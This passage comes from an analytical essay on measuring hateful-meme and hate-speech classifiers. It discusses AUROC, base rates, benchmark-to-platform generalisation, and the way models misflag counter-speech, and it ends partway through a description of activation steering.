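Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.90 requires *d* = 1.81. A threshold that wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless posts must be 3.09 standard deviations above their average score. That is 3.09 − 1.81 = 1.28 standard deviations above the average score of hateful posts, and only 10% of hateful posts score that high. The next table gives the results for four thresholds, again for a million posts, of which 0.29% are hateful.

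| False positive rate | Recall | Hateful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3% | 82 | 100 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 290 | 1,000 | 23% |
| 1% | 30% | 880 | 10,000 | 8% |
| 10% | 70% | 2,040 | 100,000 | 2% |

An AUROC of 0.90 is about what the best systems achieve. Mei and colleagues' two-stage system scores 0.911 on Hateful Memes, and Sharma and Patil report 0.93 for their own model on HarMeme. Neither system's scores are necessarily normally distributed, and the assumption of normality is least reliable in the extreme tails, where these thresholds lie. Actual recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% could be much better than 10%, or worse, and it can't be determined from AUROC alone.

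Under the same assumption, the error rates of the three models in the previous table imply an AUROC of about 0.88 for LLaVA, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.89 for GPT-5.1. These estimates are rough, especially for LLaVA, which had three false positives. But they suggest that the models may rank memes about equally well and differ mainly in how readily they answer "Hateful". Someone comparing them by AUROC would see almost no difference between a model that misses 17% of hateful memes and one that misses 75%.

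The statistician David Hand made a more theoretical objection in 2009, which Flores and colleagues restate. If a model's scores are accurate probabilities, its AUROC is equivalent to an average over different assumptions about how bad a false positive is compared with a miss. The weight of each assumption depends on how often the model gives the corresponding score. The weights can therefore differ between two models, and the person comparing them chooses neither set. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) presents a similar result, in which AUROC is a kind of accuracy averaged over different mixes of positive and negative cases, which the user doesn't choose either.

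*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* also criticizes AUROC for leaving out calibration. If a classifier's scores are calibrated, 95% of posts that score 0.95 are hateful. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on memes of which 35% are hateful, and a platform then uses it where 0.29% are. If nothing else about the posts changes, its AUROC will stay the same, but only about 9% of posts scoring 0.95 will be hateful. The platform in the first section's example automatically removed posts above that score.

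### When the answers are only yes or no

Some published AUROCs reflect performance at a single threshold rather than ranking across many. For example, the general-purpose models that Sharma and Patil tested on HarMeme answered only "1" or "0", so each model's ROC curve has just one point between its endpoints. The usual way to calculate the area under such a curve is the trapezoidal rule, which *Machine Learning Assessment* (2019) describes for estimating AUROC from data.

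Call the model's recall *r* and its false positive rate *f*. The line runs straight from the bottom left corner to the point (*f*, *r*), then straight to the top right corner. The area under the first part is a triangle of size *f* × *r* / 2. The second part has a width of 1 − *f* and an average height of (*r* + 1) / 2. Adding the two areas gives

AUROC = (*r* + 1 − *f*) / 2

This is the mean of recall and the true negative rate, the share of harmless posts that the model does not flag. Li lists it under its more usual name, balanced accuracy. It describes performance only at the threshold where the model's answer changes from no to yes, whereas researchers chose AUROC because it does not depend on a single threshold.

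Calculated this way, the AUROC is 0.62 for LLaVA, 0.69 for Qwen and 0.81 for GPT-5.1, instead of 0.88, 0.86 and 0.89. LLaVA now looks far worse than GPT-5.1, mostly because it seldom answers "Hateful". Both calculations are valid, but they measure different things, and a reader who sees only "AUROC" can't tell which one a paper used.

Papers sometimes compare AUROCs from graded scores with AUROCs from yes-or-no outputs. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025), a statistics paper, compares a model that estimates the risk of releasing defendants before trial with an existing tool that only recommends release or detention. It explains that the tool's AUROC comes from coding those recommendations as 0 and 1, and its graph shows the tool as a single point. Sharma and Patil also make this kind of comparison, using graded scores for their own model and yes-or-no answers for the general-purpose models. If the general-purpose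 models' underlying scores were normally distributed, the same answers would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.71 for GPT-5.5, instead of the published 0.78 and 0.61, and Sharma and Patil's model would lead by a smaller margin.

### What AUROC is good for

Since AUROC compares hateful posts with harmless ones in pairs, it doesn't change when one kind becomes rarer. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, gives this as a reason to distrust AUROC. In its example, a tool has an AUROC of 0.70, and about 70% of its "high-risk" flags are right when half of the people it rates go on to be violent, 25% when a tenth do, and 10% when 3% do.

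Li considers the same stability a strength. Li simulated 156 datasets that differed in prevalence but not in size or in the relationships between the variables, then used 18 measures to evaluate five kinds of model and a random guesser on them. AUROC varied least with prevalence and ranked the models most consistently. Li argues that a measure that rises or falls just because positive cases become more common is partly describing the data instead of the model. This stability is an advantage for Hateful Memes, whose test sets contain different shares of hateful memes. The two papers are compatible, because AUROC can show which of two classifiers ranks better without showing how many of that classifier's flags will be wrong on a given platform.

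Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024), in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, defend AUROC against a 2023 critique by Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, who argued that it is misused in high-stakes prediction. They consider AUROC useful, but reply that many of the problems come from relying on any single metric, and that going back to accuracy would be worse. They also argue for examining more than one threshold, because data change after a model goes into use, and a model that did well at one threshold on the test data may not do well at that threshold later.

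The best case for AUROC in moderation is triage. If reviewers can look at only so many posts a day, only the order of the scores determines which posts they see. Flores and colleagues find that AUROC suits this situation, provided that nobody knows in advance how many posts the reviewers will get through. In the earlier normal example with an AUROC of 0.90, reviewers who looked at the 10,000 highest-scoring posts out of a million would find about 850 of the 2,900 hateful posts, compared with about 29 if they picked 10,000 at random. More than 90% of the posts they reviewed would be harmless, which would be unacceptable for automatic removal, but a reviewer can leave those posts up. Real classifiers can also rank well. In Tonneau and colleagues' sample, about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores.

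*GatedCLIP* makes much the same argument for using AUROC as its main score, saying that platforms work at different thresholds and need to decide what to review first. The argument is sound, but it doesn't make a low AUROC useful. If scores are normally distributed, then at *GatedCLIP*'s AUROC of 0.66, only about 120 of the reviewers' 10,000 posts would be hateful.

Average precision is an alternative that falls more when mistakes are near the top of the list. McDermott and colleagues show that the decision to use it should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare positive cases are, which is the reason many papers give for recommending it. Average precision suits a platform that mainly wants to avoid false positives among its highest-scoring posts. It is less suitable if missing hateful posts is the greater worry, because it gives the least weight to mistakes further down the list,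 where hateful posts have low scores.

Tuning a model for average precision can also favour some groups over others. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with positive cases making up 5% of one and 1% of the other, and repeatedly adjusted a model's ranking to improve its average precision. The ranking improved mainly within the first group, and in one version of the experiment it got worse within the second. When they adjusted for AUROC instead, the ranking improved within both groups. If the groups were two language communities on a platform, tuning a classifier for average precision could improve detection where hate speech is common and neglect the community where it is rarer.

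Baker and colleagues accept that some thresholds matter more than others and suggest partial AUROC, which covers only a chosen part of the curve. For automatic removal, that could be the part with a false positive rate below 0.1%. A platform could calculate this partial AUROC from a large sample of its own posts, but researchers can't calculate it from Hateful Memes because the main test set has 500 harmless memes, so a single false positive makes the rate 0.2%.

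## Do benchmark results carry over to real posts?

The previous section applied error rates from benchmark memes to a million ordinary posts, which assumes that a model makes the same share of mistakes on both. Researchers have tested part of this assumption by running meme classifiers on memes from other sources. The best test would use a random sample of everything people post. Such a sample exists for tweets, but apparently not for memes.

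### Early tests on Pinterest and 4chan

Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Memes in the Wild*, collected 2,840 memes from Pinterest and used a sample of them to test models that Kiela and colleagues had trained on Hateful Memes. The best model that used both image and text, a late-fusion system, had an F1 score of 0.499 on memes from the benchmark and 0.377 on Pinterest memes. In both sets, 37% of the memes were hateful.

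About a quarter of the total drop in F1 score came from having to read the text in the images. Hateful Memes supplies each meme's words in typed form, but on a platform a program has to extract them from the image. When the researchers made the system do this with the benchmark's own memes, its F1 score fell to 0.471.

The rest appeared only with the Pinterest memes, which had more varied formats. About 15% were only text and 7% were screenshots, for instance of conversations, whereas nearly all the benchmark's memes are captioned pictures. The benchmark therefore contains hardly any memes in the same format as the neighbour's screenshot from the first section. The two causes overlap, because text-reading software tuned for one collection did poorly on the other.

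These results call for some caution. The models were weak to begin with, since flagging every meme would have given an F1 score of 0.54 on either sample. The Pinterest labels are also rough. A meme counted as hateful if it turned up in a search for something like "sexist memes", and as harmless if the search used words like "wholesome" or "food". A cartoon mocking sexists could easily appear in the first search, and a model that didn't flag it would have been marked wrong.

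One kind of model, a simple classifier using CLIP's representation of the image and also trained on Hateful Memes, didn't get worse. It scored 0.556 on the benchmark and 0.569 on Pinterest. Kirk and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's earlier training on about 400 million images and captions from the internet.

*Feels Bad Man* (Jennifer, Tahmasbi and colleagues, 2022) tested one of the best models from Facebook's competition on 1,751 memes from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. The model's AUROC was 0.56, barely better than chance. It caught about 180 of the 750 hateful memes and wrongly flagged about 150 of the 1,001 harmless ones. Errors in text extraction can't explain this failure, because the researchers had corrected the extracted text by hand.

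The same team trained models on about 2,000 memes from the board, and the models reached an AUROC of 0.99 on other memes from it. A score that high suggests that the board's hateful memes look very similar, and that a model can learn their style quickly without learning much about hate elsewhere.

### Newer models on unfamiliar memes

Both tests used models that predate today's vision-language models, but the problem also appears in later work. In *Text or Image?* (2024), Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues trained three older designs on each of three collections: Hateful Memes, HarMeme and MAMI, whose memes are labelled for misogyny. When trained on MAMI, VisualBERT had an F1 score, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes, of 0.85 on MAMI, 0.51 on Hateful Memes and 0.39 on HarMeme.

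They also found that classifiers trained only on text, with no memes, did about as well on an unfamiliar collection as the meme classifiers. The ability that carried over between collections was apparently mostly that of recognising hateful words. Hateful Memes was supposed to prevent models from relying on such words.

Larger models have the same weakness. The fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B from Mei and colleagues has an AUROC of 0.911 on Hateful Memes, but on HarMeme it scored 0.58 with its learned classifier and 0.65 when it answered in words. Qwen2-VL-7B had already scored 0.65 on HarMeme before any training on memes, so training on Hateful Memes hadn't helped. In tests by Bhaskar and colleagues, fine-tuning a newer Qwen model on Hateful Memes raised its accuracy there from 68.6% to 74.8% but lowered its accuracy on MAMI from 78.7% to 74.1%. Three of the systems that Sharma and Patil trained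 on PrideMM had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.84 on that dataset, but none of their systems scored above 0.63 on Hateful Memes.

Some of these drops reflect a change of definition, but platforms face similar changes whenever they revise their rules or a new event produces new memes.

Mei and colleagues have a partial remedy that doesn't require retraining the model. The model retrieves the labelled memes from the new collection that are most similar to the meme in question and uses their labels to classify it, giving closer matches more weight. This raised the AUROC on HarMeme from 0.58 to 0.89, not far below the 0.93 of a model trained on HarMeme itself. With the same method, a model trained on HarMeme reached only 0.77 on Hateful Memes, perhaps because of the confounders. The method also depends on people having already found and labelled examples of the new kind of meme.

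General-purpose models are steadier across languages than specialist models. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* compared the two on memes originally made in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. A specialist trained on Spanish memes did well on Italian ones, but specialists' performance fell sharply in languages less similar to the one they were trained on. The general-purpose models did better on average, although the results of even the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, varied widely between languages. GPT-4o-mini also tended to flag harmless or sarcastic memes for containing slang or aggressive words when its instructions were in the meme's own language instead of English.

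### Does the text of the post help?

People usually write something alongside a meme when they post it, and nearly all meme benchmarks leave that text out. This matters a great deal for counter-speech. If the neighbour types "These are my friends, and they are home" above the screenshot instead of on it, a classifier that processes only the image gets the same input as it would for the original hateful meme.

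Xing, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?*, tested whether models can use the text of the post a meme appears in. They collected 2,455 memes with their posts from X, 4chan and the Chinese platform Weibo, 1,318 of them hateful. The labels take the post into account, so a model given the post should miss fewer hateful memes and wrongly flag fewer harmless ones.

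We can calculate approximate error rates from the published precision and recall. In each cell, the first figure is for the meme alone and the second is for the meme with its post.

| Model | Accuracy | Hateful memes missed | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 20% → 11% | 6% → 20% |
| Gemini 3 | 67% → 73% | 58% → 40% | 4% → 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87% → 86% | 17% → 13% | 9% → 15% |
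| GLM-4.1V-9B | 77% → 77% | 42% → 37% | 1% → 6% |

All four models missed fewer hateful memes and flagged more harmless ones. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly moved, but its false positive rate more than tripled. On a platform where harmless posts outnumber hateful ones by hundreds to one, that would be a terrible trade. The models seem to have treated the post mainly as more material in which to find hate, when it could also have shown them that a meme was harmless. (Three weaker models behaved differently. Two flagged less of everything when they saw the post, and one flagged every meme either way.)

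The collection makes this pattern more likely. More than half of the memes come from 4chan, where the text around a harmless meme is often hostile too. Three models proposed the labels, and people reviewed the disagreements and voted on the results. The table leaves out Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had the highest accuracy of the models tested, because it was one of those three. Xing and colleagues also dropped memes whose labels remained ambiguous and those with long text in the image. That probably removed many screenshots of conversations, including some of the cases where context matters most.

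### A random sample of tweets

None of these collections shows how a classifier would do on everything that people post. The clearest evidence comes from *HateDay*, which covers only text. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) started with nearly all the tweets from 24 hours in September 2022, about 375 million. They left out retweets and drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages: Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. They also drew 20,000 each for the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya, where people tweet mainly in English, for a total of 240,000 tweets.

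Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label stood. They first practised on batches of 100 posts until they agreed well enough. In the main task, all three gave the same label to 93.4% of the tweets. This figure is a poor measure of how well they agreed on hate, because most tweets are obviously neutral. The annotators disagreed about roughly 16,000 tweets, and only about 1,700 in the whole sample were hateful.

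On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, with rates ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. The same group's later audit, the source of the 0.29% in the previous section, found a lower average, so even careful estimates for one platform can differ by a factor of two. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful were between 2.5 times (in French) and 19 times (in Portuguese) as common as hateful ones.

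The researchers then tested models that were publicly available in August 2024, including open-source hate speech classifiers, two small language models with 8 billion parameters each, and the Perspective API, a widely used service that rates the toxicity of text. They compared results on HateDay with results on two more common kinds of test. One was a large pool of academic hate speech datasets, and the other was HateCheck, a suite of functional tests that each use a set of short cases to check one ability. Across all models, languages and countries, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay.

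The best model beat the 9.4% average in every language except Turkish, but most results were still poor. Perspective scored 38% in French and 34% in Spanish, but only 10% in English and Arabic. The highest score was 43%, for tweets from India.

### How much of the gap is prevalence?

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the usual tests greatly overestimate how well models work on real posts. That is right for a platform deciding whether to trust a classifier's flags, but average precision depends on how common hateful content is in the test set. Random scoring would get about 69% on HateCheck, where Bhaskar and colleagues put the share of hateful cases at 68.8%, and 0.7% on HateDay. Compared with chance, the models did far better on HateDay than on HateCheck.

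The normal-distribution assumption from the previous section lets us roughly estimate how much prevalence affects average precision. Hateful posts make up 23% of the nine academic text datasets that Aggarwal and colleagues used, which is typical for such datasets. At that prevalence, an average precision of 40% implies that the average scores of hateful and harmless posts are about 0.7 standard deviations apart. If that distance stays the same and prevalence falls to 0.7%, average precision falls to about 2%. The table shows the same calculation for HateCheck.

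| Test | Share hateful | Average precision | Expected at 0.7% prevalence with the same ranking ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 69% | 87.2% | about 3% |
| Academic datasets | about 23% | 40% | about 2% |
| HateDay | 0.7% | 9.4% | 9.4% |

Prevalence alone could explain the whole fall, and the models ranked real tweets better than their other scores would predict. This holds even if only 10% of the posts in the academic datasets were hateful, which would give an expected figure of about 6%. The calculation is crude because it treats averages over many models and languages as if they described one classifier. But there is good reason to expect this result, because researchers built the nine datasets by searching for posts with slurs, so even the harmless posts in them tend to resemble hate speech. Most random tweets are about something else and are easy to recognize as harmless.

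This is consistent with the previous section's guess that false positive rates are higher on Hateful Memes than on ordinary posts. But automatic removal would still take down too many harmless tweets, because they outnumber hateful ones by about 140 to one.

### Which tweets the models got wrong

The most common problem the researchers measured was offensive language that wasn't hateful. On average, it accounted for 32% of the 50 tweets that the best model scored highest in each sample. In five of the twelve samples, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones at the very top of the ranking. Insults and swear words appear in both kinds of tweet.

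Tonneau and colleagues also read the neutral tweets that scored highest. Many mentioned hate speech without endorsing it, such as one asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Some differed from a hateful statement by a few letters. A substantial share were replies whose meaning depended on a tweet that neither the model nor the annotators could see. Some of those replies may have been hateful, in which case the model was right and the label wrong. The researchers didn't count these types separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

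A hateful tweet counted as missed if the best model didn't put it in the top 1% of scores. Attacks on political groups were over-represented among the misses in ten of the twelve samples, and attacks based on gender in seven. Attacks based on religion or race were mostly under-represented. Political hate is common in real tweets, making up two thirds of all hate in the German sample, but academic datasets cover it much less. The best model did better when the targets in a language's or country's datasets more closely matched the targets in its tweets (a correlation of 0.76 across the twelve samples). There was no such relationship with the amount of labelled data.

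Some of this is a disagreement about definitions. HateDay's annotators labelled "Greens are vermin" as hateful, but a model that followed the Hateful Memes definition, which doesn't cover political affiliation, would be right not to flag it.

The best evidence that training matters independently of how common hate speech is comes from Nigeria, where two models were tested on the same tweets. Perspective had an average precision of 8.6%, compared with 30.9% for a classifier built for Nigerian Twitter. HateDay's guidelines drew partly on the definition and instructions used to label that classifier's training data, so the classifier had learned nearly the same idea of hate that HateDay's annotators applied.

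### How many tweets would people have to review?

Tonneau and colleagues consider the public models too error-prone to remove posts automatically, so they also estimated how many hateful tweets people would find by reviewing those with the highest scores. If reviewers read the top 1%, they would find 20–40% of the hateful tweets in most languages and countries. At the average prevalence, about one in five of the tweets they read would be hateful. If they read the top 10%, they would find 70–90% in most places, though only 40% in Turkish, and about one in twenty of the tweets they read would be hateful. The top 10% amounts to 19,300 tweets a day for Kenya, which a modest team could review, and 5.1 million a day for English.

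A platform could probably do better with its own models, which can use things like a user's history, the surrounding conversation and reports from other users. Public models have also improved since 2024, though GPT-5.1's precision on real tweets was still very low.

The sample is large but contains few hateful tweets per country, from 31 for Kenya to 430 for India. (430 would be 2.2% of India's sample, not the 1.7% that the paper gives elsewhere.) With 31 hateful tweets, finding or missing one changes a model's recall by about three percentage points, so the results for single countries and languages are much less certain than the averages. All the tweets also come from one day on Twitter, before it became X.

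### No equivalent for memes

There appears to be no published random sample of memes, images or videos labelled for hate. Even recent collections of real memes select for it. *AHA-Memes* (2026) gathered about 71,000 Arabic memes and used a vision-language model's guesses about which were hateful to choose 5,000 for people to label. The paper calls the result "balanced and representative", but its 37% share of hateful memes reflects how the memes were chosen. Hateful memes that the model didn't recognise were also less likely to be chosen, so a test on the collection may make similar models look better at finding hate than they are.

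As a result, nobody outside the platforms knows what share of ordinary memes is hateful, or how often a given classifier would flag the harmless ones. HateDay can't provide either figure because it consists of tweets. Its results suggest that random memes would be easier to classify than benchmark memes overall, but a joke that depends on a picture may cause errors that a tweet doesn't.

Researchers can sample real posts effectively on at least one platform. In *Just Another Hour on TikTok*, Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025) developed a way to collect more than 99% of the TikTok posts from a chosen period and used it to gather a full hour of them. They estimated what share of the videos show children and what share contain AI-generated material. The same method could supply videos for annotators to label for hate.

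The labelling would be a large but feasible job. If memes are hateful as often as the tweets in HateDay, a random sample of 70,000 would contain about 490 hateful ones, nearly as many as the main test set of Hateful Memes. It would also contain enough harmless ones to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%. Three annotators who each spent 20 seconds on every meme would need about 1,200 hours in total, roughly a quarter of the time annotators spent building Hateful Memes.

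## Why is counter-speech mistaken for hate?

Many of the neutral tweets that the models in HateDay scored highest repeated hateful words without endorsing them. Philosophers of language call this mentioning words, as opposed to using them. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. Quoting someone is also a kind of mention. In the first section's invented example, one person used the words "Send them home" about a Muslim family, and the neighbour who shared a screenshot of that post to disagree with it only mentioned them.

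Counter-speech often has to repeat part of what it answers. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared 1,826 hateful or false statements with replies to them. The longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words.

### How classifiers learn to react to words

A classifier learns which features of its training posts go with the label "hateful". If slurs and the names of minority groups appear mostly in hateful posts, the classifier gives a higher score to any post that contains them, including one that condemns hate. The way researchers collect training data makes this likely. They search for posts with slurs, and they often ask annotators something like whether the text "contains" hateful language. A post that quotes a slur to condemn it does contain hateful language, so a literal-minded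 annotator could answer yes.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, found such a pattern in HateXplain, a widely used text dataset. Of the sentences containing any of their chosen neutral words for minority groups, 85% had the label "hate speech". They also tested five commercial moderation services in 2024, partly by replacing a minority group's name with a majority group's in the same sentence. Sentences with the word "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half were harmless.

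Hartmann and colleagues sorted 928 false positives by type and found that counter-speech made up 6% to 9% of them, depending on the service. That share depends on how much counter-speech the datasets contained, so it doesn't show how often the services flag counter-speech.

### How often do they flag counter-speech?

Gligorić and colleagues measured that rate, and also tested whether confusing use with mention helps to explain it. For hate speech, they took pairs of hateful statements and replies from two existing collections and kept only replies that human experts had written. For misinformation, mostly about COVID-19 vaccines, they used replies by social media users and recruited volunteers. They then set two tasks. In the first, a language model had to decide whether each text used the harmful language or mentioned it. In the second, the model had to decide whether the text was hate speech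 or misinformation. They also gave the second task to ordinary classifiers. These are some of the results for hate speech:

| System | Counter-speech wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen | 24% | 78% |
| Perspective, "identity attack" score | 21% | 33% |
| Perspective, "toxicity" score | 20% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

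The published percentages fit a test with 90 replies, so GPT-4's 9% is 8 replies and has a margin of error of five percentage points.

GPT-4 did worse at telling use from mention, and mistook 20% of the counter-speech about hate for use. Across both topics, it flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for use as harmful, compared with 4.5% of the others. So it usually judged harm correctly even after mistaking mention for use. The difference in rates doesn't prove that the first mistake causes the second, because a confusingly written reply could cause both.

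Other results suggest that particular words contribute to these errors. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of replies to hate against Jews and 9% of those to hate against people of colour, but only about 1% of those to hate against women or migrants. Quotation marks, the clearest written sign of a mention, didn't help. Among replies about misinformation, GPT-4 flagged 25% of those with quotation marks and 10% of those without. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote word for word when the original language is more extreme.

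### Does explaining the difference help?

The researchers then rewrote GPT-4's prompt to explain the difference between use and mention, state that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, give examples, and tell the model to reason step by step. The share of counter-speech about hate that GPT-4 wrongly flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80% to 78%. The instruction alone reduced the rate of wrongful flags to 5.4%, and the examples alone to 5.0%. The improvement is based on few cases, since the published reduction of 82.6% fits a fall from 23 errors to 4. For counter-speech about misinformation, the full prompt reduced wrongful flags from 10.2% to 4.2%.

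This is encouraging for platforms, because changing a prompt is much cheaper than retraining a model. People may disguise hate as counter-speech, a risk that Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge but didn't test.

Prompting seems to help less with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight systems, four of them built for moderation, on 300 posts labelled by members of the relevant communities. No system's decisions reliably matched the labels. Some systems could take definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use in their prompts, but the definitions changed those systems' explanations more than their decisions.

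Someone who reclaims a slur uses the word rather than just referring to it. Counter-speech usually contains a clue, such as "calling people that is wrong", that a prompt can tell the model to look for. But whether a slur is reclaimed may depend on who is speaking, and a definition doesn't include that information. The general-purpose models in this test, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also far behind the best models of 2026.

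### Some counter-speech is rude

Experts who write replies for a dataset are probably more polite than people arguing on a forum. In *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026) studied replies to newcomers in 104 hateful communities on Reddit. They used a language model to find counter-speech and Perspective to measure toxicity. On average, counter-speech was less toxic than hate speech but 88% more toxic than the other replies.

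Hickey and colleagues checked whether quoted abuse could explain the toxicity of counter-speech. They removed quoted passages, replaced common slurs with neutral words and measured toxicity again. The average hardly changed, so most of the toxicity apparently came from the repliers' own words.

Classifiers can flag counter-speech because it contains insults of its own, not only because they confuse use with mention. A person who answers a racist post with "you're a pathetic idiot" is using an insult. Perspective defines toxicity as rudeness that is likely to make people leave a discussion, so a high score for this reply is correct by that definition. It becomes a false positive when a platform treats the score as a sign of hate. In the terms that Herrmann and colleagues use for memes, the reply is uncivil but not intolerant. A prompt about quotation wouldn't prevent this error, because the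 reply doesn't quote anything.

The Reddit result has limits. In a manual check, about a fifth of the replies that the language model had confidently labelled as counter-speech were something else. Removing quotations and slurs still leaves paraphrases and group names, which can also raise a score. An average score doesn't show how many replies would cross a platform's threshold.

The study mainly examined how counter-speech affects the people who receive it. Newcomers who had posted hate and received counter-speech were about two percentage points less likely to post in another discussion in the same community. Toxic counter-speech also drew more toxic replies.

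### Testing one ability at a time

Typical test sets contain too little counter-speech for errors on it to show in the overall score. Functional tests, an idea from software engineering, avoid this problem by scoring each ability separately. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) chose the tests in *HateCheck* partly by interviewing 21 people who worked on online hate at 16 non-profit organisations. Several interviewees were worried about counter-speech. One described people who quoted a hateful post to call out its author and were flagged by the system themselves.

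HateCheck has 3,728 short English texts in 29 tests, 18 for hateful content and 11 for harmless content. The researchers wrote most of the texts as templates with a gap for the name of a group, so that each of seven groups appears equally often. Each harmless text differs as little as possible from a hateful one. The researchers kept only texts where at least four of five annotators agreed with the intended label, and they left out humour because people disagree about when it is hateful.

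Two of the tests cover counter-speech. One uses texts that quote hate to condemn it, and the other uses texts that refer to it without quoting, such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." Perspective correctly classified only 15.6% of the first kind and 18.4% of the second, although it flagged 98.6% of the explicit statements of hatred, such as "I hate [group]". It detected hateful phrases but usually failed to recognise when someone was objecting to them.

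Perspective wrongly flagged about 83% of HateCheck's 314 counter-speech cases, compared with about 20% of the expert replies that Gligorić and colleagues used. HateCheck's cases are short, so the hateful phrase makes up much of the text. The experts' replies often add an argument or a correction, which makes the phrase a smaller share of the text. Perspective may also have changed between the two tests. There is no single error rate for counter-speech, and a reply that repeats a whole hateful post, as the neighbour's does, is probably among the hardest cases.

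SiftNinja, another commercial service, correctly left about 80% of the counter-speech unflagged, but it flagged only 8% of the explicit statements of hatred. Its accuracy on counter-speech came mostly from flagging very little.

Scoring texts in pairs makes this kind of success easier to spot. Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, wrote pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, and counted a pair as right only if a system labelled both sentences correctly. One pair is "She was called [slur]", labelled misogynistic, and "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong", labelled harmless. A system that flags both, or neither, is 50% accurate but gets no pairs right. On pairs with slurs, the best of five simple classifiers labelled 93% of sentences correctly and got 82% of pairs right. A leading language model got everything right, but it had access to the test's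 design. Such sentences are also hard to label, since "She was called [slur]" could be a woman's friend reporting abuse.

The problem also occurs in languages other than English. Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual HateCheck*, tested a classifier in ten of them. Its accuracy on texts that quote hate to condemn it ranged from 61% in Polish to 10% in Arabic. It scored only 22% in Portuguese, although it had been trained on hate speech data in Portuguese and not in Polish or Arabic.

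### A functional test for memes

In May 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues published FBHM, which applies the same idea to memes. Four researchers drew up about 800 kinds of meme and chose 500 that they all agreed would work with different target groups. They made ten versions of each, 5,000 memes in all, changing only the group: Muslims, Jews, Black people, white people, women, men, transgender people, gay people, immigrants or disabled people. Two experts independently labelled the 500 base memes as hateful or not, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.84.

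The memes cover 25 functions in five categories: image formats, disguised text (including ways that people try to get hateful posts past filters), visual structure, indirect meaning such as sarcasm, and harmless memes that resemble hateful ones. Because every joke appears with every group, researchers can tell whether a model has trouble with a group or with a kind of joke. In an ordinary collection, a model may do worse on jokes about Muslims than on jokes about women only because those jokes are harder.

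The main score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 score for hateful memes and the F1 score for harmless ones. Tossing a coin for each meme would score about 49 out of 100 on FBHM. The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracy and macro-F1, assuming each model gave an answer for all 4,500 test memes.

| Model | Macro-F1 on Hateful Memes | Macro-F1 on FBHM | Hateful memes missed (FBHM) | Harmless memes flagged (FBHM) |
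|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3, no fine-tuning | 68 | 46 | 29% | 78% |
| Qwen-3, fine-tuned on Hateful Memes | 74 | 46 | 28% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70 | 52 | 35% | 60% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74 | 50 | 26% | 73% |

Bhaskar and colleagues describe these scores as nearly random, but most of the errors are harmless memes flagged as hateful. The fine-tuned Qwen-3 caught most of the hateful memes but also flagged four out of five harmless ones. Fine-tuning on Hateful Memes had raised its score on that benchmark by six points but did not improve its score on FBHM. Another open model, Pixtral, was 65% accurate on FBHM, higher than any model in the table, because it labeled almost everything hateful.

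FBHM's harmless memes were designed to be difficult, so these rates would be much lower on ordinary posts. But the rates suggest that the models react strongly when a group's name appears near hostile words. Bhaskar and colleagues used software to cluster similar false positives and see what they had in common. Harmless memes with odd fonts or capital letters formed the largest cluster for all three models they examined, Qwen-3, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. Counter-speech was another recurring problem for all three, and the researchers consider it the most important for fairness.

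Their idea of counter-speech is broader than HateCheck's. Their examples include "When all [group] haters decide to catch up" and other memes that put the word "hate" next to a group without attacking it. These test whether a model wrongly flags memes because of hateful vocabulary, which matters for counter-speech, but few of them answer a particular hateful post. Some of the labels are also open to dispute. When a researcher reviewed 200 of the memes, one in the counter-speech function, about disabled people, seemed hateful, so the model may have been right to flag it.

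### Steering a model away from the mistake

Bhaskar and colleagues also tried to correct these errors without changing the model's own weights, the numbers it learned in training. A vision-language model processes a meme in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Their method adds a fixed list to the output of every layer:

new output = old output + *c* × *α* × *v*

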